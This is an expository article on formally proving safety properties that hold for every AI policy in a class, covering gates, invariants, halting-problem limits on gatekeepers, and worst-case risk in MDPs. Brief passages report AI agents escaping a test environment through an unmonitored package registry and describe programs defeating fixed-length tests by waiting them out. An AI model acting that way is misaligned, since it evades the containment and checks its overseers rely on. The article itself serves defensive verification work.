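# Proving Safety Properties for Every Possible AI Policy

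## What it means to prove something about every policy

At each step, an AI agent receives information, takes an action, and receives more information in return. The agent's policy is the rule that maps what it has seen so far to its next action, or to a probability distribution over actions. A chess program has a policy, and so does a language model that issues commands to a computer. Formal verification, the branch of computer science that uses mathematical proof to establish facts about systems, often deals with one system at a time, but some of its results hold for every policy in a whole class.

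Such results are useful in practice because companies replace language models every few months. Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, observe that a safety argument tied to one model is out of date almost as soon as it is written. A theorem about every policy in a class still applies after the model is replaced. But most interesting classes are infinite, or too large to check one policy at a time.

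### Policies, environments and safety properties

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) defines its basic terms very generally. A history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far, where a reward is a number that scores the agent's performance. A policy is a function $\pi : \mathcal{H}^* \to \Delta(\mathcal{A})$, where $\mathcal{H}^*$ is the set of finite histories and $\Delta(\mathcal{A})$ is the set of probability distributions over the available actions. The environment is everything the agent interacts with, represented as a function from a history and an action to a distribution over the next observation and reward. Together, the policy and the environment determine the probability of any history, which is the product, over all its steps, of the probability that the policy picks the recorded action and the probability that the environment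 returns the recorded observation and reward.

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a simpler kind of environment. It has states, actions and known transition probabilities, and the next state depends only on the current state and the chosen action. A policy in an MDP may still depend on the whole history. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) follows Martin Puterman's textbook classification, in which the broadest set contains all policies that use the full history and may randomise. Markovian policies depend only on the latest state, stationary policies keep the same rule over time, and deterministic policies never randomise. Any of these sets can serve as a policy class, the set of policies that a claim covers. A universal guarantee is a single theorem stating that every policy in a class satisfies some property.

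The properties at issue here are safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. Leslie Lamport introduced the term, together with its counterpart "liveness", in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (1977). In the definition that Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, use, a property $P$ is a set of infinite runs. It is a safety property if every run outside $P$ has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair:

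$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i \;\forall \beta : \; \sigma_i \beta \notin P,$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the first $i$ states of the run $\sigma$ and $\beta$ is any infinite continuation. "Never transfer more than $500 to one recipient in a day" is a safety property, because the transfer that crosses the limit settles the matter. A liveness property requires instead that something good eventually happens, such as a reply to every request.

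A policy satisfies a safety property in a given environment if no possible run of the policy in that environment violates the property. When chance plays a large part, researchers often prove that the probability of a violation stays below a chosen limit.

### Three tasks that are easy to confuse

Baheri and Wei's certificate is a theorem that bounds the probability that an agent behind a filter causes irreversible harm within a fixed number of steps. It holds for every controller (their word for a policy) that executes only actions the filter permits, including controllers that read the entire transcript, change over time and randomise. Baheri and Wei also ran one filter with seven controllers, six of them built on open-weights language models, and recorded no unsafe outcome in 1,050 episodes. Those runs are evidence about the seven controllers tested, and the theorem is needed to cover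 any others. Tools for analysing MDPs are used to answer the same kind of question. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021) gives the example of verifying that, under all possible strategies, a robot enters a hazardous location at most 1.5 times on average in its first 20 steps.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a different task. An AI assistant produces short programs, and a gatekeeper who sees nothing but their code has to permit or refuse each one. The class now includes both safe and unsafe programs, so the gatekeeper needs a way to tell them apart. The ideal tool would be a decision procedure, an algorithm that always halts and correctly determines whether each program is safe.

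*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) reviews methods for another task, verifying a single trained neural network. The engineer fixes a network $f$, a set $\mathcal{X}$ of possible inputs and a set $\mathcal{Y}$ of unsafe outputs, and a tool determines whether any input in $\mathcal{X}$ leads to an output in $\mathcal{Y}$. In the survey's example, a robot has an obstacle directly ahead, $\mathcal{X}$ contains every sensor reading within a noise margin of the nominal one, and the unsafe output is "forward". A proof of safety here covers every input in $\mathcal{X}$, but for only one policy, so engineers have to redo it if they retrain the network.

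Success or failure at one of these tasks implies little about the others. If a universal guarantee holds for a class, judging its members is trivial because the answer is always yes. A single unsafe policy in the class makes the universal guarantee false, but the gatekeeper's problem remains meaningful and may be very hard. Kang and Kim (2026) make a related point in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*. No single procedure can sort all programs into safe and unsafe, but this does not rule out proving that a particular program is safe.

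### Two senses of "cannot be enumerated"

The statement that nobody can enumerate the policies in a class has two meanings, the first of which is that the class is uncountable. There are infinitely many finite histories, but one can number them $h_1, h_2, h_3, \ldots$ Suppose that $\pi_1, \pi_2, \pi_3, \ldots$ is a complete list of the deterministic policies with two actions, 0 and 1. Now define a policy that, on each history $h_n$, takes the action that $\pi_n$ does not take. This policy differs from every policy on the list, so the list was incomplete, and the set of policies is uncountable. *What Syntax Cannot See* (2026) proves the corresponding result for functions that read derivation histories of unbounded length, and attributes it to the infinite number of histories. The number of possible outputs does not matter as long as there are at least two. Computable policies are countable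 because each has a finite program, so all but countably many policies are impossible for any computer to run.

A limit on the length of the interaction makes the number of deterministic policies finite without making it manageable. With $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions, $|\mathcal{O}|$ observations and $h$ steps, *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011) gives the number of deterministic policies for one agent as

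$$|\mathcal{A}|^{\frac{(|\mathcal{A}||\mathcal{O}|)^h - 1}{|\mathcal{A}||\mathcal{O}| - 1}}.$$

For two actions, two observations and ten steps this is $2^{349525}$, a number with more than 105,000 digits.

In the other sense, a set is computably enumerable if an algorithm can list its members, even if the algorithm can never rule out a non-member. *Order-theoretic models for decision-making* (2024) gives an equivalent textbook definition for sets of natural numbers: the set is empty or consists of all the outputs of some computable function. Some useful policy classes meet this condition. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) notes that the programs that compute a policy in linear time are easy to enumerate.

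Pérez-Acle proves that no algorithm can list exactly the safe programs. An algorithm can list the unsafe ones by running every program for longer and longer and reporting each one that commits a violation, but no mechanical procedure can confirm every safe program as safe. The size of the set is not the obstacle, since every program is a finite text and the safe programs are therefore countable.

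A universal guarantee can get around both obstacles, because its proof need not visit the policies at all.

### A counter with a gate

Consider a counter that starts at 0. At each step a policy reads the history and requests either +1 or 0. A gate between the policy and the counter refuses +1 when the counter is at 3 and passes on every other request. Write $c_t$ for the value of the counter after $t$ steps and $r_t$ for the policy's next request. Then

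$$c_0 = 0, \qquad c_{t+1} = \begin{cases} c_t & \text{if } c_t = 3,\\ c_t + r_t & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases} \qquad r_t \in \{0,1\}.$$

Induction over steps proves that $c_t \le 3$ for every policy and every $t$. The counter starts at 0, so the bound holds at the start. Suppose the counter is at most 3 after $t$ steps. If it is 3, the gate blocks any increase and it stays at 3. If it is 0, 1 or 2, a single request raises it by at most 1, so it reaches at most 3. In both cases the bound holds after $t+1$ steps, so it holds for every $t$.

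The proof assumes only that each request from the policy is 0 or 1. The theorem therefore holds for policies that are random or hostile, policies that contain a copy of the gate's code, and the uncountably many policies that no computer can run.

The condition $c \le 3$ is an invariant because it is true at the start and every permitted step preserves it. Kang and Kim describe the usual safety proof as an invariant that holds in every initial state, still holds after every step and rules out a violation. Each requirement concerns a single state or a single step, so a finite proof can cover infinitely many runs. Alpern and Schneider treated this method as the standard way to prove safety properties, and Lamport credits the idea to a 1975 paper by Ed Ashcroft.

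Finding the right condition can take some work. For instance, the counter also never equals 5, but a direct induction on "$c \neq 5$" fails. A counter at 4 would satisfy that condition, and since the gate refuses only at 3, a request of +1 would then produce 5. The counter never reaches 4, but "$c \neq 5$" does not exclude that value. One has to prove the stronger condition $c \le 3$ and derive $c \neq 5$ from it.

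Gates of this kind exist for real agents. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) describes a payments assistant whose gate keeps a running total for each recipient and day, and allows a transfer only if the new total stays within a cap. Ray calls a gate sound if the record of executed actions is safe for every possible stream of proposed actions, which is again a claim about all policies. For more complicated rule sets, *Tether* (2026) states the desired invariant as a theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and has a language model attempt the induction. The full rule set in its benchmark has 24 rules, and the finished proof applies to runs of any length.

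The theorem limits the counter but not the requests, so a policy can keep requesting +1 forever. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) makes the same distinction for a gate that checks a language model's proposed actions. No sequence of model outputs can make a correct gate execute an action it denies, but the model can still propose that action.

The proof also assumes that the counter changes only through the gate. Kang and Kim recount that in July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated test environment through its package registry, a path the monitoring did not cover. Assumptions like this belong to the trusted base, which is everything that a proof does not establish but that must be correct for the proof to apply to the real system. Kang and Kim list four such conditions for any safety proof: the proof checker accepts only valid proofs,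 the underlying axioms are consistent, the formal definition captures what people mean by safety, and the mathematical model matches the deployed system.

### The same counter without the gate

Without the gate, the update is $c_{t+1} = c_t + r_t$. The class contains the policy that always requests +1, and under that policy the counter reaches 4 after four steps. This one policy is enough to make the universal claim false. The induction fails only at the step from 3 to 4, which the gate had prevented.

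If a class of policies contains every function from histories to actions, then for any run the environment allows, some policy in the class can produce that run. "Every policy is safe" therefore means the same as "no permitted sequence of actions can lead to a violation", which is a statement about the environment alone. If this is true, something outside the policy makes it true, such as a gate, a physical limit or a missing permission. Verification engineers can therefore replace the AI with an unconstrained or "havoc" model, which may return any value of the permitted type at every step.

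For any particular AI, the stand-in is an over-approximation, a simpler model that includes every real behaviour and perhaps some unreal ones. Suppose the gate is back in place and the actual policy only ever requests +1 twice. The real counter takes the values 0, 1 and 2, while the model also reaches 3. A proof that the model never exceeds 3 also holds for the real system. If the requirement were that the counter never exceed 2, the model would violate it but the real system would not, so the engineer would get a false alarm.

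A very loose over-approximation is useless. *SpecRL* (2026) points out that a description of a program can pass verification and still convey nothing, because every possible implementation satisfies it. An example here would be "the counter always holds a whole number". Marzari and colleagues report the same problem in neural networks, where coarse bounds on the outputs may neither certify nor refute a property. A common remedy is to split the inputs into smaller regions and compute tighter bounds on each.

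Instead of imposing an outside limit, we can restrict the proof to a smaller class of policies, those that request 0 whenever the history already contains three requests for +1. An equally short induction shows that the bound of 3 holds for this class without any gate. Whoever runs the agent then has to establish that its policy belongs to the class.

Suppose a checker reads deterministic programs and is meant to certify those that keep the ungated counter at 3 or below. The checker is sound if it never certifies an unsafe program, and complete if it certifies every safe one. A checker that certifies only programs with no instruction to request +1 is sound but incomplete, because it rejects a safe program that requests +1 twice and then stops. A checker that runs each program for 100 steps and certifies it if the counter has stayed at 3 or below is complete but unsound, because it certifies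 a program that waits for 100 steps and then requests +1 forever. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes soundness as preventing missed violations and completeness as preventing false alarms. Pérez-Acle's theorem rules out a checker that is both sound and complete for arbitrary programs, even one that may run forever on the programs it does not certify.

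## An arbitrary program submitted to a gatekeeper

The largest class of policies that computers can run is the class of all programs. Some programs are unsafe, so no safety guarantee can cover them all, and a gatekeeper must instead sort the safe programs from the unsafe ones. In Pérez-Acle's version of this task, a program is unsafe if it ever performs one forbidden operation, pictured as opening a safe. No algorithm can sort every program correctly, even with the full code, the exact rule and unlimited time.

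### The halting reduction

The proof starts from Alan Turing's halting problem, the task of determining whether a given program $M$ eventually halts on a given input $w$. Suppose a program $D$ always gave the right answer. One could then write a program $G$ that takes the code of any program and uses $D$ to find out whether that program halts when given its own code as input. $G$ runs forever if $D$ returns "halts", and halts if $D$ returns "runs forever". If $G$ is given its own code, whichever answer $D$ returns about $G$ is wrong, so $D$ cannot exist.

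An algorithm can still list the pairs $(M, w)$ for which $M$ halts on $w$, by running every program on every input for longer and longer. No algorithm can list the other pairs. If one could, running the two algorithms side by side would decide whether any given $M$ halts on $w$, because each pair would eventually appear on one of the lists.

To carry this over to safety, take any $M$ and $w$ and write a program $p_{M,w}$ that simulates $M$ on $w$ internally and opens the safe if the simulation halts. It does nothing else that an observer could see. Then

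$$p_{M,w} \text{ is safe} \iff M \text{ never halts on } w.$$

Writing $p_{M,w}$ is a mechanical task, so a gatekeeper that sorted all programs correctly would solve the halting problem. Nor can there be a weaker gatekeeper that eventually approves every safe program, never approves an unsafe one, and runs forever on some unsafe ones, because it would provide a way to list the pairs $(M,w)$ for which $M$ never halts.

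The programs that cause the difficulty can be short and ordinary. Pérez-Acle's example is a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem, is true. Running the program for a million steps revealed no violation. The same test caught a similar program at step 1,001. That program was based on the false conjecture that every square is below one million. A proof of Goldbach's conjecture would clear the first program, but the reduction shows that no single method can clear all the safe ones.

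The construction of $p_{M,w}$ follows *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, in which Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) asked whether people could contain an agent far more intelligent than any human. A Max Planck Society news release, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, describes their result as showing that no single algorithm can determine whether an AI would harm the world. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that total containment is impossible in principle. This goes further than the reduction, which rules out only containment methods that must first predict what an arbitrary program will do. In a 2016 draft, they had argued that strict containment requires simulating the superintelligence's program, but containment can also mean blocking an action when a program attempts it.

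Rice's theorem extends the impossibility to almost any question about behaviour. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) uses a version about properties of the function that a program computes, which may be undefined on inputs where the program runs forever. If at least one computable function has the property and at least one lacks it, no algorithm can determine for every program whether its function has the property. The theorem does not cover questions about the text of a program, such as whether its description has at most 100 states, and these may be easy.

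Opening a safe is an action, not part of a computed function, so Pérez-Acle proves a counterpart for visible behaviour. The proof uses a silent program, which runs forever without doing anything visible, and a rule that allows it but forbids some other program $q$. A third program silently simulates $M$ on $w$ and behaves like $q$ if the simulation halts. If $M$ never halts, an observer cannot distinguish this third program from the silent one, so it complies with the rule. If $M$ halts, the third program violates the rule. Therefore, no algorithm can list all the compliant programs. For a rule that forbids the silent program, the same construction shows that no algorithm can list all the violators.

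### Confidentiality and response

Safety is the easiest to check of the three requirements that Pérez-Acle compares, because an algorithm can at least list every program that violates it. Confidentiality requires a program that reads one secret bit to publish the same sequence of values whether the bit is 0 or 1. The observer sees what the program publishes but not when. Response requires a program to answer every possible input eventually. For confidentiality and response, no algorithm can list all the compliant programs, and none can list all the violators. The proofs use five small programs, each built from a machine $M$ and an input $w$.

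| Requirement | What the program does | If $M$ halts on $w$ | If $M$ never halts on $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Simulates $M$ on $w$, then opens the safe | Violates | Complies |
| Confidentiality | Simulates $M$ on $w$, then publishes the secret bit | Violates | Complies |
| Confidentiality | Publishes 0 at once if the bit is 0; if it is 1, simulates $M$ on $w$, then publishes 0 | Complies | Violates |
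| Response | On input $n$, simulates $M$ on $w$ for $n$ steps; runs forever if $M$ has halted by then, and otherwise answers 0 | Violates | Complies |
| Response | On every input, simulates $M$ on $w$, then answers 0 | Complies | Violates |

No algorithm can list every program in a category from the last column, because it would also reveal which machines never halt. For safety, that column contains only "complies". For confidentiality and response, it contains both outcomes, so no algorithm can list all the programs that comply or all those that violate the property. Leaks are hard to confirm because a run that has stopped publishing for good looks the same as one that is slow. A hypothetical device that solved the halting problem would decide safety but not confidentiality or response. Those would require a second device that could solve the halting problem for programs that use the first.

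Pérez-Acle also identifies exactly which behavioural rules let an algorithm list every compliant program. These are the rules for which a finite record of a program's visible actions can prove compliance, and for which an algorithm can list the records that do so. "Publish a signed attestation before acting" is one such rule, because nothing the program does later can undo its compliance. "Never open the safe" is not, because the program's next step could always violate it. Pérez-Acle advises people who write rules for AI agents to use the first kind if they need machine-checkable evidence of compliance.

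### The safe program that a rulebook omits

A gatekeeper could certify only some of the safe programs. Pérez-Acle represents such a gatekeeper as a rulebook, a verifier that checks a proposed certificate for a program and always halts. Ordinary proof checkers fit this description. A rulebook is sound if no unsafe program has a valid certificate. For any sound rulebook, one can write down a safe program that it fails to certify.

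This program, $q$, searches all possible certificates for a valid one of its own safety, and opens the safe if it finds one. (Kleene's recursion theorem allows a program to refer to its own code.) If such a certificate existed, $q$ would find it and open the safe, which contradicts the soundness of the rulebook. So no certificate exists, and $q$ searches forever without opening the safe. The code of $q$ consists of the verifier and a fixed wrapper, so for any verifier of $n$ bits there is a safe program of $n + O(1)$ bits ($n$ plus a constant) that it cannot certify. Pérez-Acle built $q$ for four simple certifiers of 64 to 409 characters, and the wrapper added 938 to 949 characters. No certifier approved the program built against it, and none of the four programs opened the safe in 100,000 steps.

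Anyone who knows that the rulebook is sound can follow this argument, conclude that $q$ is safe, and add $q$ to the rulebook as a special case. The larger rulebook is still sound, but the same construction produces another safe program that it omits.

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, argues for a similar limit by another route. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ of a string $x$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. In Hasan's model, $x$ records a single interaction, consisting of an input, the AI's output and the rule that applies, and $P(x)$ means that the output complies with the rule. Let $T$ be a sound formal theory whose proofs an algorithm can list. Hasan proves that for all sufficiently large $n$, $T$ cannot prove any statement of the form

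$$P(x) \wedge K(x) > n.$$

If $T$ could prove $K(x) > n$ for some $x$, a program could go through the proofs in order until it reached a statement of this form, and then print the $x$ in it. That program needs to contain only a description of $T$ and the number $n$, so its length is at most $c_T + O(\log n)$ for some constant $c_T$. So $K(x) \le c_T + O(\log n)$, which contradicts $K(x) > n$ for large $n$.

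The theorem does not support Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant interaction above a given complexity. It concerns proving $P(x)$ and $K(x) > n$ together, and the difficulty comes from $K(x) > n$. Gregory Chaitin had already shown in 1974 that formal theories cannot prove such statements for large $n$. $T$ may still be able to prove $P(x)$ by itself. For example, if the rule permits every output, a one-line proof covers every $x$, however complex. Checking a rule about stopping distances takes a finite calculation on the recorded input and output, and the written calculation is a proof. Pérez-Acle's construction avoids this problem because there the rulebook cannot certify that $q$ itself is safe.

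### Time limits

In practice, operators stop programs after a time limit, which makes the gatekeeper's question decidable. Running a program in a sandbox for $T$ steps shows whether it opens the safe within $T$ steps. Pérez-Acle proves that, in the worst case, even a clever reading of the code cannot give the answer much sooner. For any checker $D$ that always halts, one can write a program $d_T$ that runs $D$ on $d_T$'s own code, then opens the safe if $D$'s verdict is "permitted" and does nothing if it is "forbidden". If $D$ finished early enough for $d_T$ to act within the $T$ steps, its verdict would be wrong. A checker that is always right must therefore run for roughly $T$ steps on $d_T$, up to a constant factor if machines can simulate one another efficiently. Yet the code of $d_T$ is short, because its length grows only with the logarithm of $T$.

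Pérez-Acle tried this on eight checkers with budgets from 8 to 1,024 steps. The one that simulated the program for the full budget was right every time and took $T+1$ steps. The other seven were each wrong about their own adversary at every budget. They included one that simulated the program for half the budget and one that searched the code for the forbidden instruction.

The theorem is also relevant to the objection that real computers are finite. A program with $m$ bits of memory has at most $2^m$ configurations. If it has not opened the safe after $2^m$ steps, it has returned to an earlier configuration and will repeat itself forever, so $2^m$ steps of simulation are enough to decide whether it is safe. For 100 bits, that is about $10^{30}$ steps. Setting $T = 2^m$ in the theorem gives a program whose length is proportional to $m$ and on which a correct checker needs on the order of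 $2^m$ steps.

But that program has to run the checker, which may take more than $m$ bits of memory. For programs that stay within $m$ bits, Pérez-Acle proves the weaker result that a correct checker must use at least about $m$ bits. A proof that checking these programs also requires $2^m$ steps would imply that some problems solvable with a modest amount of memory have no fast algorithm. Complexity theorists write this as P ≠ PSPACE, and Gumbau Mezquita has to assume it to prove a similar claim.

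Few random programs seem to defeat a checker. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions, and 1.6% of them were unsafe. Among the unsafe programs of 24 instructions, an 8-step test missed 30.2%, a 16-step test missed 2.9% and a 32-step test missed 0.2%. A 64-step test missed two unsafe programs in the whole sample, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none.

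Longer tests did not eliminate the errors for confidentiality. With 64 steps or more, the test wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of compliant programs, depending on program length. At 4,096 steps, it rejected 5,434 compliant programs. Each of these publishes the same endless sequence for both values of the secret bit, but at different speeds, so one run is ahead of the other wherever the test stops.

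These rates apply to instructions drawn at random. They are a poor guide to code that a capable model writes to get past a known test, because a program can defeat any fixed limit by waiting until the test is over.

### Systems that always halt

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that no algorithm can verify arbitrary AI systems, and propose that developers build only systems that are certain to halt. They assume a computable judge function that determines whether an output is acceptable for a given input. A feed-forward neural network performs a fixed number of operations, so it always halts. If its input has $L$ bits, one can decide whether every output is acceptable by running the network on all $2^L$ inputs and applying the judge to each result, although this is impractical.

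Melo and colleagues prefer a filter that replaces any output the judge rejects with a default that the judge accepts. With this filter, every halting model complies, for the same reason that every policy behind the gate keeps the counter at 3 or below. They also suggest starting from a few components proven to be aligned and combining them only through operations that preserve alignment. This produces an infinite family of aligned systems without anyone having to verify an arbitrary one.

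Autonomous agents complicate the proposal because they run in loops. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* that a language model may always finish its answer while the agent built around it calls the model endlessly. They suggest a global step counter that eventually forces the agent into a final state. They acknowledge that a halting system may still be misaligned, and claim only that halting makes the question decidable.

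Even that claim needs a further condition, a limit on input length. Pérez-Acle describes a program that, on input $n$, outputs 1 if a machine $M$ halts on input $w$ within $n$ steps and 0 otherwise. The program halts on every input, but determining whether it ever outputs 1 would require solving the halting problem. The procedure of Melo and colleagues works because their networks, besides always halting, take inputs of a fixed length. An agent with a step limit and a maximum message size would meet both conditions.

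Gumbau Mezquita objects that restricting AI to finite, halting machines only moves the difficulty elsewhere. The objection relies on a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 about finite structures. A finite structure is a finite set of objects with relations between them, such as the states of a small computer and the transitions that connect them. According to Trakhtenbrot's theorem, no algorithm can list the sentences of first-order logic that are true in every finite structure. (First-order sentences combine statements about individual objects using "for all", "there exists", "and", "or" and "not".)

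The proof is another reduction from the halting problem. For any machine $M$, a sentence $\varphi_M$ can describe a run of $M$ from start to halt, laid out on a grid of time steps and memory cells. This sentence is true in some finite structure exactly if $M$ halts, so "not $\varphi_M$" is true in every finite structure exactly if $M$ never halts. An algorithm that listed every sentence true in all finite structures would therefore identify every machine that never halts, which no algorithm can do. Gumbau Mezquita infers that exhaustive search can certify safety in one fixed finite structure, but no algorithm can certify it across all possible finite hardware configurations.

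The theorem is correct, but it does not refute Melo and colleagues, whose procedure applies to one given system of a known size. Whether all policies are safe in one fixed finite model is also a question about a single structure. Suppose an ungated counter can hold only the values 0 to 7 and stays at 7 once it gets there. There are uncountably many policies for choosing requests, but only eight states and two possible requests in each. One can find every value that any policy can produce by following these sixteen transitions from 0.

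Trakhtenbrot's theorem also allows proofs that cover infinitely many finite structures. It rules out an algorithm that works for every sentence, but a particular sentence may have a short proof. For instance, the induction for the gated counter still works if the gate refuses +1 at some number $k$ other than 3, so one proof covers gated counters of every finite size.

Gumbau Mezquita adds that verification can be intractable even in a single fixed structure. This result is about the hardest specifications in partial fixed-point logic, a very expressive language. Checking whether a system can reach a forbidden state is easier, because that property can be expressed in least fixed-point logic, and Gumbau Mezquita says properties in that logic take only polynomial time to check. The practical obstacle is the size of the structure, since each extra bit of memory doubles the number of states.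 The objection is stronger for a system that can rewrite itself, because a certificate for one configuration may not apply to the next.

### A finite horizon without a probability gap

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) is mostly about designing agents that accept correction and shutdown, but it also considers how to verify an agent that an attacker may have altered. Proposition 4 shows that no algorithm can decide which pairs of an agent and an environment belong to EVERBAD, the set of pairs with a positive probability of ever producing a catastrophic behaviour. The proof uses an agent that idles unless a given program halts, in which case it misbehaves.

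Corollary 1 extends this to agents that can consult an oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions ordinary programs cannot. Nayebi takes it to show that no scheme in which AI systems help people supervise other AI systems, such as a debate between two AIs, can certify safety without a time limit. But the agents in the corollary have the same oracle as their overseer. Pérez-Acle shows that an overseer with a halting oracle could decide the safety of ordinary programs.

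The corollary also misclassifies EVERBAD as a set defined by a condition that must hold at every time. The formula in the appendix actually describes the safe pairs, which are those outside EVERBAD. Once this is corrected, the result agrees with Pérez-Acle's asymmetry, in which a finite run can show that a program is unsafe but not that it is safe.

Nayebi then restricts the check to a limited number of steps $H$ and calls the result a "decidable island". A pair now counts as safe if the probability of catastrophic behaviour within $H$ steps is exactly zero. According to Proposition 5, a randomised algorithm can decide this in polynomial time with a small chance of error. In the appendix, the algorithm simulates the pair many times, adds noise to protect privacy, averages the results and reports "SAFE" if the estimated probability is below 1/4.

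This algorithm does not decide the property in the proposition. If an agent misbehaves in one run out of ten, the estimate will be close to 0.1 and the algorithm will report that the agent is safe. Sampling can distinguish a probability of zero from a probability of at least one half, but neither the proposition nor its proof assumes that no pair has a probability in between. A lower threshold would require more runs. It takes about three million runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million failure at least once.

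Changing the threshold would not fix the proposition as stated. Consider an agent that assigns random values to the variables of a logical formula and misbehaves only if they make the formula true. Its probability of misbehaving is zero exactly if no assignment satisfies the formula. An efficient algorithm for Nayebi's problem would therefore solve satisfiability efficiently, which complexity theorists do not expect to be possible. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites a related 2025 result by Yao, who identifies settings where verifying a strict safety requirement is as hard as showing that a formula has no satisfying assignment.

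If each random choice has finitely many outcomes, the finite-horizon property is still decidable by trying every combination. However, the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of choices. Sampling can put an upper bound on the probability of failure in a reasonable time, for one agent in one environment over $H$ steps.

### What a gatekeeper can still guarantee

A gatekeeper may not need to admit every safe program. In Pérez-Acle's admission theorem, $P$ is the set of safe programs and $O$ is the set of safe programs that the gatekeeper has a duty to admit. The gatekeeper succeeds if the set $A$ of programs it admits satisfies

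$$O \subseteq A \subseteq P.$$

A gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict can succeed if and only if some set $A$ between $O$ and $P$ is decidable. If the gatekeeper may keep some programs waiting forever, an algorithm only needs to be able to list the members of $A$. When $O$ contains all the safe programs, $A$ must equal $P$ and the task is impossible. A smaller $O$ can make the task easy. For example, if the gatekeeper only has to admit programs that load a number and return it, it can recognise them from their text.

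Several existing systems work this way. The Linux kernel's verifier for eBPF, a format for small programs that extend the operating system, admits the programs it can prove safe and rejects the rest. In proof-carrying code, each program comes with a proof that the host checks. These methods reject some safe programs, and a crude method may reject many. Pérez-Acle tested a rule that admits only machines with no forbidden operation anywhere in their description. It admitted 71.9% of all safe machines with three states and 47.3% of those with five.

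Alternatively, the gatekeeper can admit every program and control what it does. Suppose that a gate blocks the operation that opens the safe. The program $p_{M,w}$ then cannot open the safe, whether or not $M$ halts, and neither can the Goldbach program, $q$, $d_T$, or any other program that runs behind the gate. One theorem covers them all, without anyone having to work out what each would have done otherwise. Such a theorem is compatible with the impossibility results, which rule out only a procedure that sorts every program as safe or unsafe. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, likewise maintains that the argument of Alfonseca and colleagues does not rule out practical work on the foundations of AI safety.

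As with the counter, the theorem applies only if nothing can bypass the gate. The gate must also detect the forbidden operation when a program attempts it. This is feasible for opening a safe but much harder for "harming people", and Pérez-Acle cautions that the forbidden operation in these theorems is a specified event, not a model of harm.

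## Every policy in a Markov decision process

If an ungated counter can hold only the values 0 to 7, sixteen transitions show everything that any policy can make it do. An MDP adds chance, so the useful claim is usually a bound: under every policy, the probability of ever reaching a bad state is at most some threshold $\lambda$. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, define the number that settles this claim,

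$$V_{\max}(s) = \sup_{\pi} \Pr{}^{\pi}(\text{a run from } s \text{ ever reaches a bad state}),$$

where $\pi$ ranges over every possible policy. That is an uncountable class, yet for a finite MDP a single calculation gives the exact value.

### The worst policy in a four-state example

Take an MDP with four states: $s_0$, $s_1$, a goal state and a bad state. A run ends when it reaches the goal or the bad state.

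| State | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $s_0$ | a | $s_1$ with probability 0.2, otherwise the goal |
| $s_0$ | b | $s_1$ with probability 0.5, otherwise the goal |
| $s_1$ | c | the bad state with probability 0.1, otherwise the goal |
| $s_1$ | d | the bad state with probability 0.3, otherwise back to $s_0$ |

Write $x_0$ and $x_1$ for the worst-case risk from $s_0$ and $s_1$. No action in $s_0$ leads straight to the bad state, so the risk there is the chance of moving to $s_1$ times the risk from $s_1$. Action d carries an immediate risk of 0.3, and with probability 0.7 it returns the agent to $s_0$, where the danger starts again. The worst policy picks the larger risk in each state:

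$$x_0 = \max(0.2\,x_1,\; 0.5\,x_1), \qquad x_1 = \max(0.1,\; 0.3 + 0.7\,x_0).$$

These are Bellman equations, which express the value of a state through the values of its successors. Action b is riskier than a, and d is riskier than c, so $x_0 = 0.5\,x_1$ and $x_1 = 0.3 + 0.35\,x_1$. Solving these gives $x_1 = 6/13$ (about 0.462) and $x_0 = 3/13$ (about 0.231). The risk from $s_0$ is therefore at most 0.25 under every policy, but a bound of 0.2 would be false, because the policy that always chooses b and d has a risk of $3/13$.

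For any finite MDP with transition probabilities $P$, the equations are

$$x(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is bad,}\\ \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, x(s') & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

### Why memory and randomness add no risk

The equations allow one choice per state, but a policy may also choose at random or behave differently on its tenth visit to $s_1$. To see why the bound covers such policies, we assign 0.25 to $s_0$, 0.5 to $s_1$, 1 to the bad state and 0 to the goal, then compute the average number assigned to the next state under each action. In $s_0$, this average is 0.1 for a and 0.25 for b, neither of which exceeds 0.25. In $s_1$, it is 0.1 for c and $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.25 = 0.475$ for d, both below 0.5.

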